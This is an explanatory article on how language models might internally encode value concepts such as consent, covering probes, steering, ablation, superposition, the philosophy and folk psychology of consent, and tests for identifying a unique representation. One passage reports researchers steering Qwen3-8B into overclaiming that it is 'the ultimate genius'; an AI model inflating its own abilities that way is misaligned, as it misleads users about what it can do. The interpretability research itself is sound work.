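# Whether language models encode value concepts as single directions, subspaces or compositions of simpler features

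## What are directions, subspaces and compositions inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and the field of mechanistic interpretability studies what those numbers represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. Researchers have found patterns in them that correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge, the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. Evaluative concepts such as consent, harm, fairness and loyalty are a harder case. People dispute where they begin and end, and consent at least seems to have parts, since someone who agrees under threat, or without knowing what they are agreeing to, has not really consented. A model might represent such a concept as a single direction in the space of its internal numbers, a region of several dimensions,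 something curved, or a combination of simpler pieces. The answer affects how far anyone can trust a monitor meant to detect the concept, or an edit meant to change it.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model by current standards). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

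Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

At any layer, a token's vector equals its original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers usually average the activations over its tokens or use the last token's activation.

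The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix that touches it to match, and end up with a model that behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect the 1,207th number to mean anything in particular, and researchers look for directions instead. (Inside an MLP things are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately there. Those numbers are the "neurons" that some interpretability work studies one by one.)

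### Directions and subspaces in small numbers

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two texts describe a patient who freely agrees to an operation, and their activations are (5, 4) and (3, 6). Two more describe a patient whose relatives pressure them into it, and their activations are (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and the difference between them is (3, 4), an arrow that points from the texts about coercion towards the texts about consent. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8). A direction is such an arrow with its length ignored, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same direction.

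Projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction. To compute it, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction's arrow of length one, then add up the results. The consenting texts score 6.2 and 6.6 and the coerced ones 1.6 and 1.2, so a cut-off near 4 separates them. A new text at (2, 1) scores 2, below the cut-off, which puts it with the coerced texts.

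Cosine similarity compares two directions by taking their dot product after scaling both to length one. It is 0.96 between (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 between (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular, and −1 between (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which are opposite. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce, even though it would look weak in a two-dimensional drawing.

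With a third number in each activation, a second direction, (0, 0, 1), can track how well informed the patient is. The points reachable by adding multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a plane, which is a subspace of the three-dimensional space. An activation at (2, 1, 3) splits into a part inside the plane, (1.2, 1.6, 3), and a remainder outside it, (0.8, −0.6, 0). Splitting a concept's direction in the same way measures how much of it a few other directions account for. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses this measure, with the baseline that a random direction in 2,048 dimensions has on average only about a thousandth of its squared length inside a given plane.

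### Where concept vectors come from

The arrow (3, 4) is a difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that express its contrast. The method is simple and works well, but it needs matched texts, which used to limit it to a few concepts at a time. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, avoided this limit by having language models write the texts. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, they generated 1,000 stories per side from a one-sentence description. The two stories in each pair shared a set-up so that little besides the concept differed.

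Some researchers define a direction by a pair of contrasting concepts rather than by one concept alone. Consent, for example, could be paired with coercion, refusal or deception, and the three resulting vectors would not necessarily point the same way.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies by the total. The weights form a vector that can serve as the concept's direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes for six moral categories, including care and loyalty, to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, so many different directions could separate the examples perfectly. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the right direction. Reblitz-Richardson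 also retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of the data to check whether its direction remained stable.

Both methods require someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of dimensions. Its training minimises

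(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label. The labels can look impressively specific, though one broad concept may turn up split across several narrow features, and Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that these autoencoders miss a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods in practice.

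### Testing a concept vector

The usual first check is held-out classification, which tests whether the vector can classify texts that weren't used to make it. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Scherbakov and colleagues made vectors from stories in all but one language and tested them on the language left out, the median AUROC was at least 0.997. They also found that accurate classification takes fewer stories than a stable direction. With 8 stories per side, the vectors reached median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors for the same concept, made from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With about 500 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.99.

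A direction can also score well while tracking the wrong concept. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of a feature that is active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. It might represent bridges in general, or famous landmarks, unless it also stays weak when other bridges and landmarks appear without it. Similarly, a "consent" direction could track politeness or the word "yes".

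Even a specific direction may have no effect on what the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Later layers may never use that information, and researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether they do.

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. In the toy example, adding 5 units along (0.6, 0.8) moves the coerced text from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises its score to 7, above both consenting texts. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B as it answered a user who asked it to explain why it was better than similar systems. The model called itself "the ultimate genius" when they steered it towards overclaiming, and offered to describe its capabilities and limitations when they steered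 it the opposite way.

Ablation instead removes the direction by subtracting an activation's projection onto it. The text at (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. If the model then gets worse at judging consent, the direction was contributing something. A lack of change is hard to interpret, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering can also mislead, because a large enough push can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering only as evidence of causal influence.

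### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this toolkit leans on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form says that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea goes back at least to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah restated it as two tenets. One is composition as addition: when a feature is present, the model adds that feature's vector to the activation. The other is intensity as scaling: the more strongly a feature is present, the longer the vector added. Put together,

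activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature's direction and each a is its strength in this particular text. In the three-number example, (1.2, 1.6, 3) would mean free agreement at strength 2 and information at strength 3. A text with twice as much free agreement and the same information would sit at (2.4, 3.2, 3).

Olah's restatement partly corrected an earlier definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale. Olah thinks the second claim is the one that matters. A feature could take up several dimensions and still add and scale, so finding that consent needs three dimensions would not by itself refute the hypothesis.

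The hypothesis also comes in a strong version, that all features are linear, and a weak version, that some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples to the strong version and rightly object that the weak one is nearly impossible to refute. In their view, a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature. They show why the definition matters with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. A concept may therefore seem nonlinear only because the researcher has described it in the wrong terms. The hypothesis's tenets have also been challenged, most recently by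 Hewitt's (2026) *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which builds steering vectors that violate both.

### Superposition

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit the extra features in by using directions that are almost perpendicular, since a high-dimensional space has room for far more of these. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

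Superposition makes features interfere with each other. If five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers at about a third of that strength on each neighbour. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but they do not vanish, so a projection onto a consent direction will pick up traces of unrelated features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

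### Four ways to encode a value concept

A "value concept" here means a model's representation of an evaluative notion, such as whether the agreement in a story counts as consent. This is distinct from the model's own preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. On Gemma-3-27B in its default assistant role, the probe rated benign tasks above harmful ones, but the ranking reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. A representation of harm should not reverse in this way, because a task is equally harmful whoever chooses it, and a model playing a villain needs to recognise harm in order to choose it.

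For a value concept in this sense, there are four main candidates:

- One direction: a single line through activation space carries the concept, and an activation's position along it gives the degree to which the concept is present.
- A subspace or cone: several directions carry the concept together, and in a cone, which *From Directions to Cones* (2025) explores for the concept of truth, they combine only with positive weights, so that every direction inside it strengthens the concept.
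- A nonlinear pattern: the concept corresponds to a curved shape, or to something like the length of a vector, that adding and scaling fixed directions does not describe.
- A composition: the model builds the concept out of simpler features, which for consent might be agreement, knowledge and the absence of pressure.

Directions, subspaces and compositions can be hard to tell apart. If a model formed the concept of consent by adding up three simpler features, the result would lie in a three-dimensional subspace, and the difference between the mean activations for texts with and without the concept would still give a single direction that classified most texts correctly. The months of the year form a ring in some models' activations, but this doesn't rule out one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such rings can emerge when a network compresses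 features that are each one-dimensional.

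## What structure does the concept of consent have, and which encoding would fit it?

A single direction would fit consent if the concept comes in degrees, and a composition would fit if it has separable parts. A model trained on human text learns the concept from law, philosophy and everyday speech, so its structure in all three is relevant.

The word "consent" has several senses. Miller points out in *Consent* that it can mean the informed, voluntary agreement of an autonomous person or something close to passive acquiescence. This section is about permissive consent, which releases people from duties, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (2021). For example, a surgeon normally has a duty not to cut people open, but a patient who validly consents to an operation releases the surgeon from that duty.

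### The conditions of valid consent

*Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) summarises the standard account that bioethicists and lawyers mostly use, in which people must give consent knowingly, freely and competently. Fraud undermines knowledge, coercion undermines freedom, and incapacity undermines competence. Much of the law fits this account. For example, sex agreed to at gunpoint is usually rape, a will signed by someone with apparent dementia is voidable, and a fake doctor who carries out a "medical exam" has committed battery.

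On the standard account, consent requires agreement, information, freedom and capacity. These conditions form a logical conjunction, so consent fails if any one is missing, however fully the others are met. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that even a competent person who acts voluntarily does not give valid consent without understanding what they are authorising.

European data protection law explicitly requires several conditions to hold together for consent. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (Santos, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) turns the official guidance on consent into eight requirements joined by AND. For example, an app must properly inform its users and let them withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. But in the guidance itself, whether one condition matters can depend on another. Consent can be free despite a power imbalance, such as an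 employer's over an employee, if the employer can show that refusing would do the employee no harm. Bundling consent with other contract terms counts against it only if the contract doesn't require the data.

The requirements were also hard to apply. When three investigators independently judged 18 official examples against them, their agreement was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed on every example after a discussion. Labeling texts for a consent probe would probably be similarly difficult.

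### Clusters, degrees and thick concepts

One alternative to the strict conjunction is a weighted cluster, in which each condition adds to the case for consent and a high enough total is sufficient. Very full information might then make up for a little pressure. A cluster also makes it natural to speak of degrees of consent. The philosopher Quill Kukla has argued that sexual consent comes in degrees, as Anderson (2022) reports in *A Phenomenological Approach to Sexual Consent*. But consent could come in degrees even if one condition could not compensate for another.

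A more radical rival view is that no list of parts captures the concept. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* gives seven elements, from competence to the final authorisation of a plan, following the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, but acknowledges that the list still does not adequately express what informed consent means.

Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin concepts because they evaluate something but describe little about it. "Cruel" and "courageous" are thick concepts, and applying them seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Philosophers have long debated whether the two can be separated. If they can, cruelty might be "causing suffering for pleasure" plus "and that is bad", and valid consent might be "agreement under certain conditions" plus "so the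 act is permitted".

Opponents of this view often appeal to shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative concept covers have nothing in common that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. Consent gives this thesis some support. A doctor who warns that a patient will die without surgery puts pressure on the patient, and so does a blackmailer on a victim. It is hard to explain why only the blackmailer's pressure counts as coercion without judging which kinds of pressure are wrongful. Deciding what information is "adequate" raises the same difficulty. However, Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain shapelessness. This seems plausible, since many ordinary words, such as "game", are also hard to define in simpler terms.

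These views lead to different expectations about a model's activations:

- If consent is a conjunction, the model should represent the separate conditions, and it may or may not have a further feature for all of them holding together.
- If consent is a weighted cluster, one direction could carry it.
- If description and evaluation come apart, the consent vector should split into descriptive features and a general good-or-bad component that other values share.
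- If they don't come apart, consent should have a direction whose activity no combination of descriptive features fully predicts. Descriptions that pick out consent in surgery might then fail to pick it out in police searches.

### How people use the concept

Language models learn mostly from text by people who aren't bioethicists, and ordinary judgements of consent differ sharply from the standard account. Sommers gave 100 people a story in which Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank lies to her that he is unmarried, and Ellen agrees to sleep with him. Many philosophers would say that Ellen has not validly consented. On a scale from 0 to 100, the respondents rated her consent at 77 on average, and about a third gave the maximum. They also rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85, so they weren't using "consent" as a general term of approval. Sommers found similar judgements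 in stories about deception in surgery, police searches, medical research and contracts.

To check whether respondents only meant that Ellen had said yes, Sommers compared a lie about being married with blackmail, in which a man threatens to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. The woman agrees in both stories, and people in a pilot test had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong. Ratings of consent averaged 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. A follow-up added a woman too drunk to stand up properly. On a seven-point scale, ratings of consent averaged 5.5 for deception, 3.9 for drunkenness and 3.2 for blackmail. Respondents clearly treated freedom as a condition of consent, and probably capacity too, but their information condition was much weaker than the standard account's.

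Some lies do reduce how much consent people see. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be her boyfriend, his twin brother, the average consent rating fell to 26. Sommers suspected that people care whether a lie concerns the essence of the act, and tested this on 604 participants. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination because he wants to help students learn. In one version, the professor falsely tells him that the students will learn something new. In the other, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Participants thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but they saw less consent when the professor lied about the body part.

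In ordinary usage, then, being informed seems to mean roughly knowing which act one is agreeing to. "Essence" is hard to define, and defining it by what people say about consent would be circular. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. A linguistic test based on the word "by" predicted judgements of consent, but another based on what someone is "basically doing" did not.

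The capacity condition also works differently from what the standard account suggests. In Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2022), a man called Marvin agrees to ankle surgery. He either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't bother, or is incapable of it. Other participants read matching stories about sex or a police search. Across all three settings, consent ratings averaged 6.0 out of 7 for careful deciders, 6.4 for careless ones and 4.8 for those who lacked the capacity. In a second experiment, Marvin gave in to impulse, peer pressure or superstition, or ignored important information he could have had. None of this significantly lowered his consent ratings as long as he was capable of doing better.

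A strict conjunction would put someone without capacity near the bottom of the scale, but 4.8 is above the middle. This doesn't establish that people have a weighted concept, because people who each apply a strict rule, but disagree about what the rule is, can produce the same averages as people who all weigh the conditions. In another of Sommers's stories, a man lies about having HIV and infects his partner. The average consent rating was 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 42. That is close to the largest possible, so most people must have given ratings near one end or the other. A model trained on text from people who disagree in this way might end up with a graded concept even if few of them have one.

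Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025) studied the concept through language instead in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*. They used natural language processing and asked 1,232 participants which expressions of consent sounded acceptable and what they inferred from them. Expressions of consent suggested that the speaker is the one being acted on, and that the speaker wants the action as a means to something else, as when a patient accepts surgery to get well. Neither implication is on the bioethicists' list. A consent vector made from ordinary text could easily pick up both, and would then respond partly to who is acting on whom.

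Participants in the same research did not accept this instrumental kind of wanting as an adequate standard for sex. But Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found no sign that the effect of capacity varied between medicine, sex and police searches. So some parts of the concept may be general while others depend on the setting. Researchers should test a consent direction found in medical stories on stories about other settings before treating it as general.

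### Have language models learned the ordinary concept?

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated one of Sommers's experiments on eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, a customer wants to buy an item only for the reward points, which will help pay for a trip, and plans to give the item to charity. A shop assistant lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. Each model played 202 invented people and saw only one version of the story per session, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other.

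People rated the customer's consent at 3.7 out of 7 when the lie was about the item and 4.7 when it was about the points. The models' average ratings were 2.1 and 2.4. Seven of the eight models also rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, and seven judged that this lie mattered more to the customer. Like people, then, most models judged that the lie that mattered more did less damage to consent, which is hard to explain with the standard account alone.

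But the models' consent ratings for the two lies differed by only a third as much as people's did, and both ratings were very low. This roughly fits the standard account, on which both lies invalidate consent. Arbel tentatively suggests that safety training might have lowered the ratings. Or the models may have learned both the textbook concept and the everyday one. The story itself may also have been in their training data, since Sommers published it in 2020.

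Models can apply the conditions one at a time. When Santos and colleagues had GPT-4 check descriptions of apps against the eight requirements, it was right 96.7% of the time when an app met a requirement and 93.2% of the time when it didn't. But these figures only measure the model's answers, and a model could produce the same answers with quite different internal representations.

### A toy model with three conditions

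To see how different those representations could be, suppose a model has three perpendicular axes, for agreement (a), information (i) and freedom from pressure (f), each with a value of 0 or 1. Capacity would add a fourth axis without changing the argument. Of the eight possible cases, only (1, 1, 1) is valid consent on the standard account. The coerced patient is at (1, 1, 0) and the deceived one at (1, 0, 1).

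A linear probe trained on these cases could use the direction (1, 1, 1), which adds up the three numbers, and classify a case as consent when the total exceeds 2.5. The valid case scores 3 and the others score 2 or less, so the probe gets all eight right. Yet this model has no feature for consent itself, only three separate features that the probe combines. Perfect accuracy therefore can't show whether a model has a conjunction feature, meaning a feature with its own direction that is active only when all the conditions hold.

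The probe's direction also doesn't settle which concept of consent it has captured. Suppose we give information half the weight of the other two conditions, so that the direction is (2, 1, 2). The scores are then:

| Case | a, i, f | Score along (2, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consent | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Deceived agreement | 1, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Coerced agreement | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Informed refusal without pressure | 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
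| All other cases | | 2 or less |

A cut-off of 4.5 gives the standard account, while one of 3.5 also counts deceived agreement as consent, which is close to the everyday concept (leaving aside lies about the essence of the act). A philosopher and one of Sommers's respondents could therefore share the same direction and still disagree about Ellen. Even the directions (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so comparing directions would hardly distinguish the two concepts. To tell them apart, researchers need to check where the deceived cases fall relative to the cut-off.

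Another problem is that the direction found by difference in means depends on which cases the researcher compares. The seven invalid cases average 3/7 on each axis, so subtracting their mean from (1, 1, 1) leaves 4/7 on each, which is again the direction (1, 1, 1). But if the researcher uses only matched pairs of stories that differ in whether someone applies pressure, the difference is (1, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1), the axis for freedom. The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 1/√3, or about 0.58, although most researchers would call both of them the "consent" vector. Pairs that differ in deception give (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the vector from the coercion pairs.

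Hodges (2020) argues in *Consent and Concepts* that claims about consent are themselves contrastive, meaning that a person consents to something against a background of relevant alternatives. If so, the dependence on a contrast comes partly from the concept and not only from a flaw in the method, and "the consent vector" may be an incomplete description until someone specifies the contrast. How much real vectors depend on their contrasts has to be measured.

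Steering can mislead in the same model. Adding 0.29 units along the direction (1, 1, 1), scaled to length one, raises each of the coerced patient's numbers by 0.29/√3, or about 0.17. This moves the patient from (1, 1, 0) to (1.17, 1.17, 0.17). The total is then just above 2.5, so the probe classifies the case as consent. But freedom has risen only from 0 to 0.17, so the patient is still under nearly as much pressure as before. Most of the change came from pushing agreement and information above their normal maximum. If later layers use the total, the model will treat the operation as permitted. If they use the freedom axis directly, it may still describe the patient as coerced. An experiment that checks only whether the model now answers "yes, she consented" would miss the difference.

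### How to find a conjunction feature

Suppose the model also has a conjunction feature on a fourth axis, c, which is 1 when a, i and f are all 1 and 0 otherwise. Valid consent is then at (1, 1, 1, 1) and the coerced patient is at (1, 1, 0, 0). The usual methods mix the new feature with the old ones. The contrast with coercion becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), with freedom and the conjunction each contributing half of its squared length. The contrast with deception becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two contrasts rises from 0 to 0.5. That overlap is a useful hint of a conjunction feature, but any other feature that separates valid consent from both kinds of failure would also produce an overlap.

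To isolate the conjunction feature, a researcher can write stories for all eight combinations of the three conditions. This is a 2×2×2 design. Let x(a, i, f) be the average activation for one combination. The three-way interaction is

x(1,1,1) − x(1,1,0) − x(1,0,1) − x(0,1,1) + x(1,0,0) + x(0,1,0) + x(0,0,1) − x(0,0,0)

Anything that all the stories have in common appears four times with a plus and four times with a minus, so it cancels. The agreement axis also cancels, because two of the four cases with agreement have a plus sign and two have a minus. The information and freedom axes cancel for the same reason. A feature for a pair of conditions, such as informed agreement, cancels because it is active in x(1,1,1) and x(1,1,0), which have opposite signs. Only the conjunction feature remains, since it is active in x(1,1,1) alone. The result is (0, 0, 0, 1) if the model has such a feature,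 and zero if it has only the three original axes.

In a real experiment, the stories should stop at the patient's answer. If the surgeon operates only on patients who agree, the agreement axis will also track whether an operation takes place. The interaction is also noisier than an ordinary difference in means, because it combines eight averages instead of two. With the same number of stories in each group, its standard error is twice as large, so matching the precision of an ordinary difference takes four times as many stories per group. If the interaction were as strong as one of Scherbakov and colleagues' concepts, matching the stability they got from 500 stories per side would take roughly 2,000 stories for each combination, or 16,000 in all. They generated about two million for their own study, so 16,000 should be feasible.

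A nonzero interaction could come from a conjunction feature for consent or from a general wrongdoing feature that is active whenever any condition fails. Because the wrongdoing feature is inactive only when consent is valid, it would produce the same kind of interaction as a conjunction feature, but with the opposite sign. We can distinguish the two with stories that separate consent from wrongdoing. If a patient validly consents to an operation and the surgeon then steals the patient's wallet, a wrongdoing feature should become active and a consent feature should not change. Frank's lie to Ellen is also useful, since respondents saw both a good deal of consent and a serious wrong.

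The other explanation is curvature. Suppose the model has no conjunction feature, but the strength of some feature grows with the square root of the number of conditions met. The interaction along that feature's direction is √3 − 3√2 + 3, or about 0.49, even though the feature only counts conditions with diminishing returns. To rule this out, a researcher can measure the direction of each condition where the other two fail, for example x(0,0,1) − x(0,0,0) for freedom, and check how much of the interaction lies in the space that these three directions span. Curvature along existing directions stays inside that space, while a conjunction feature with its own direction adds a component outside it. Changing only that component would then show whether the model uses it when judging consent.

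No one appears to have published this experiment for consent inside a language model. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features found by sparse autoencoders, offers more limited evidence. It lists a feature in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, that a language model labelled "references to the concept of 'consent'". The feature is active on about one token in 4,000, and the words it promotes most strongly are "consent" and "decree", with "authorizing" a little further down. The word "decree" suggests that the feature may be tracking the phrase "consent decree", a type of court-approved settlement in American law. Such a feature may respond to the word "consent" without representing whether anyone in the text has validly given it.

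## What would make an encoding the unique correlate of a value concept?

Showing that a model's internal state represents a value concept takes more than giving the state a plausible label. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies three criteria for representation that Harding had proposed for language models. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. For example, a model would misrepresent consent if it activated its consent pattern for a deceived patient and then treated the operation as permitted.

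Philosophers disagree about whether the capacity for error belongs on the list. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), whose criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, treats it as redundant. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a list meant for diagnosing representations can leave it out. Errors are still useful in practice. When a model misjudges a story, the structure it relies on should match its mistaken answer. If a probe still gives the correct label, it has probably found information that the model ignores.

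### Five tests and a limit on size

Several structures in the same model could meet all three of Harding's criteria. To call one of them the unique correlate of consent, we need a stricter set of tests:

- Generalisation: a readout fitted in some contexts can still read the concept in new ones.
- Specificity: the structure doesn't track related concepts, such as harm or politeness, equally well.
- Causal effect: changing the structure changes the model's judgments about the concept.
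- Removal: nothing of the concept remains once the structure is gone.
- Uniqueness: any other structure that passes the other four tests is the same one, up to harmless redescription.

The tests apply to one model and one layer at a time. A concept that the model computes in layer 10 will usually still be present in layer 11, and if the encodings in the two layers counted as competing candidates, neither could be the unique correlate.

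Without the generalisation test, a direction made from medical stories could pass by tracking hospital vocabulary. But coercion is bad in every setting, so a general "something bad is happening" direction would generalise very well. We therefore also need to test for specificity, for example by checking whether the structure predicts rival labels as well as it predicts consent.

The causal test rules out information that a probe can read but the model never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The test is still fairly weak, partly because some steering methods change a model's answers without preserving how its values are arranged.

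The removal test also catches a less obvious failure, in which an intervention links two directions that are not connected in the model's own computation. Suppose one direction happens to separate consenting texts from coerced ones, though no later layer uses it, while an unrelated direction pushes the model towards answering "yes, she consented". A method that searches for effective interventions can combine them, reading the difference between texts from the first direction and moving the activation along the second. The resulting intervention generalises and changes the model's judgments.

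Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found several. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, one linked the gender of a subject to the number of the verb. Swapping in the feature's value for "woman" after "The man next to the counter" made plural verbs such as "are" more likely, though English has no such rule for a competent model to learn. Another parasite feature, in Llama-3.1-8B, seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition, and interventions on it changed the tens digit as a real carry would. But when the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that contained it, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.1%. The small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model adds without this feature.

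The whole activation space passes the removal test trivially, because removing it leaves nothing. So the structure must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes. Minimality also rules out a plane spanned by the consent direction and an unrelated one, which would otherwise pass whenever the consent direction did.

Uniqueness also matters in practice. If two different structures passed all the other tests, the phrase "the model's representation of consent" would not refer to either one in particular, and two research groups could report conflicting findings about it and both be right.

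### When two encodings count as the same

Changing a vector's length leaves its direction the same, but reversing its sign turns consent into coercion.

A subspace stays the same when we describe it with different basis vectors. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). A subspace can therefore be unique even when no direction in it is. If we keep only the cases in the previous section's toy model where the patient agrees, the axes for information and freedom remain. Valid consent is at (1, 1), the coerced patient at (1, 0) and the deceived patient at (0, 1). Removing the direction (1, 1) moves them to (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) respectively, so all three remain distinct. Removing any other single direction also leaves at least one kind of failure distinguishable from valid consent, because the two failures differ from valid consent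 in different directions. Only removing the whole plane eliminates both differences. The plane therefore passes the removal test, and it is minimal because no single direction inside it passes.

Two compositional encodings are the same only if they have the same components and combine them by the same rule. The order of the components doesn't matter, and neither does their scale as long as the rule changes to match. But encodings with the same components can use different rules. Under one rule, consent might be valid when the scores for its three conditions add up to more than 2.5. Under another, each score might have to be at least 0.8. The rules give the same result in all eight cases where each condition is either fully met or not met at all. Researchers need cases where a condition is partly met to tell them apart, such as a patient under mild pressure with scores of (1, 1, 0.6), whose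 consent is valid under the first rule but not the second.

Recovering the components uniquely requires assumptions. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, studies how to find the concepts behind a model's behaviour without labelling them first. If the concepts affect behaviour in a simple (log-linear) way, the method recovers them only up to an affine map, so each recovered component could be a mixture of agreement, information and freedom. Under the further assumption that, for each concept, two kinds of behaviour differ only because of that concept, the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale. In tests on synthetic data with two concepts and a linear mixture, the recovered components had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 and 0.76 for two methods that did not use this assumption.

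Consent fails the further assumption if the model only ever answers "valid" or "invalid", because changing any of the conditions can switch the answer. It satisfies the assumption if the model responds differently to coerced, deceived and refusing patients, because each condition then has a pair of behaviours that only a change in that condition can switch between. Experiments on compositions should therefore ask the model whether consent is valid and, if not, why.

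Rotating the whole activation space is also harmless if we adjust the weights to match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an account of the model's causal structure carries over under this kind of recoding. An encoding can be unique only relative to one way of writing the model down, but that is true of any measurement in coordinates and isn't a problem.

### The null-space argument

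A more serious objection holds that steering can't single out a vector even when the coordinates are fixed. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue for it as follows. The layers after the steered one turn an activation h into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. If we add a vector v with strength α, and α is small, the effect is approximately linear:

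logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. Now suppose that some vector w satisfies Jw = 0, so that it lies in the null space of J. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v and v + w have the same first-order effect on the output. The same holds for v + 2w, v + 3w and so on, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

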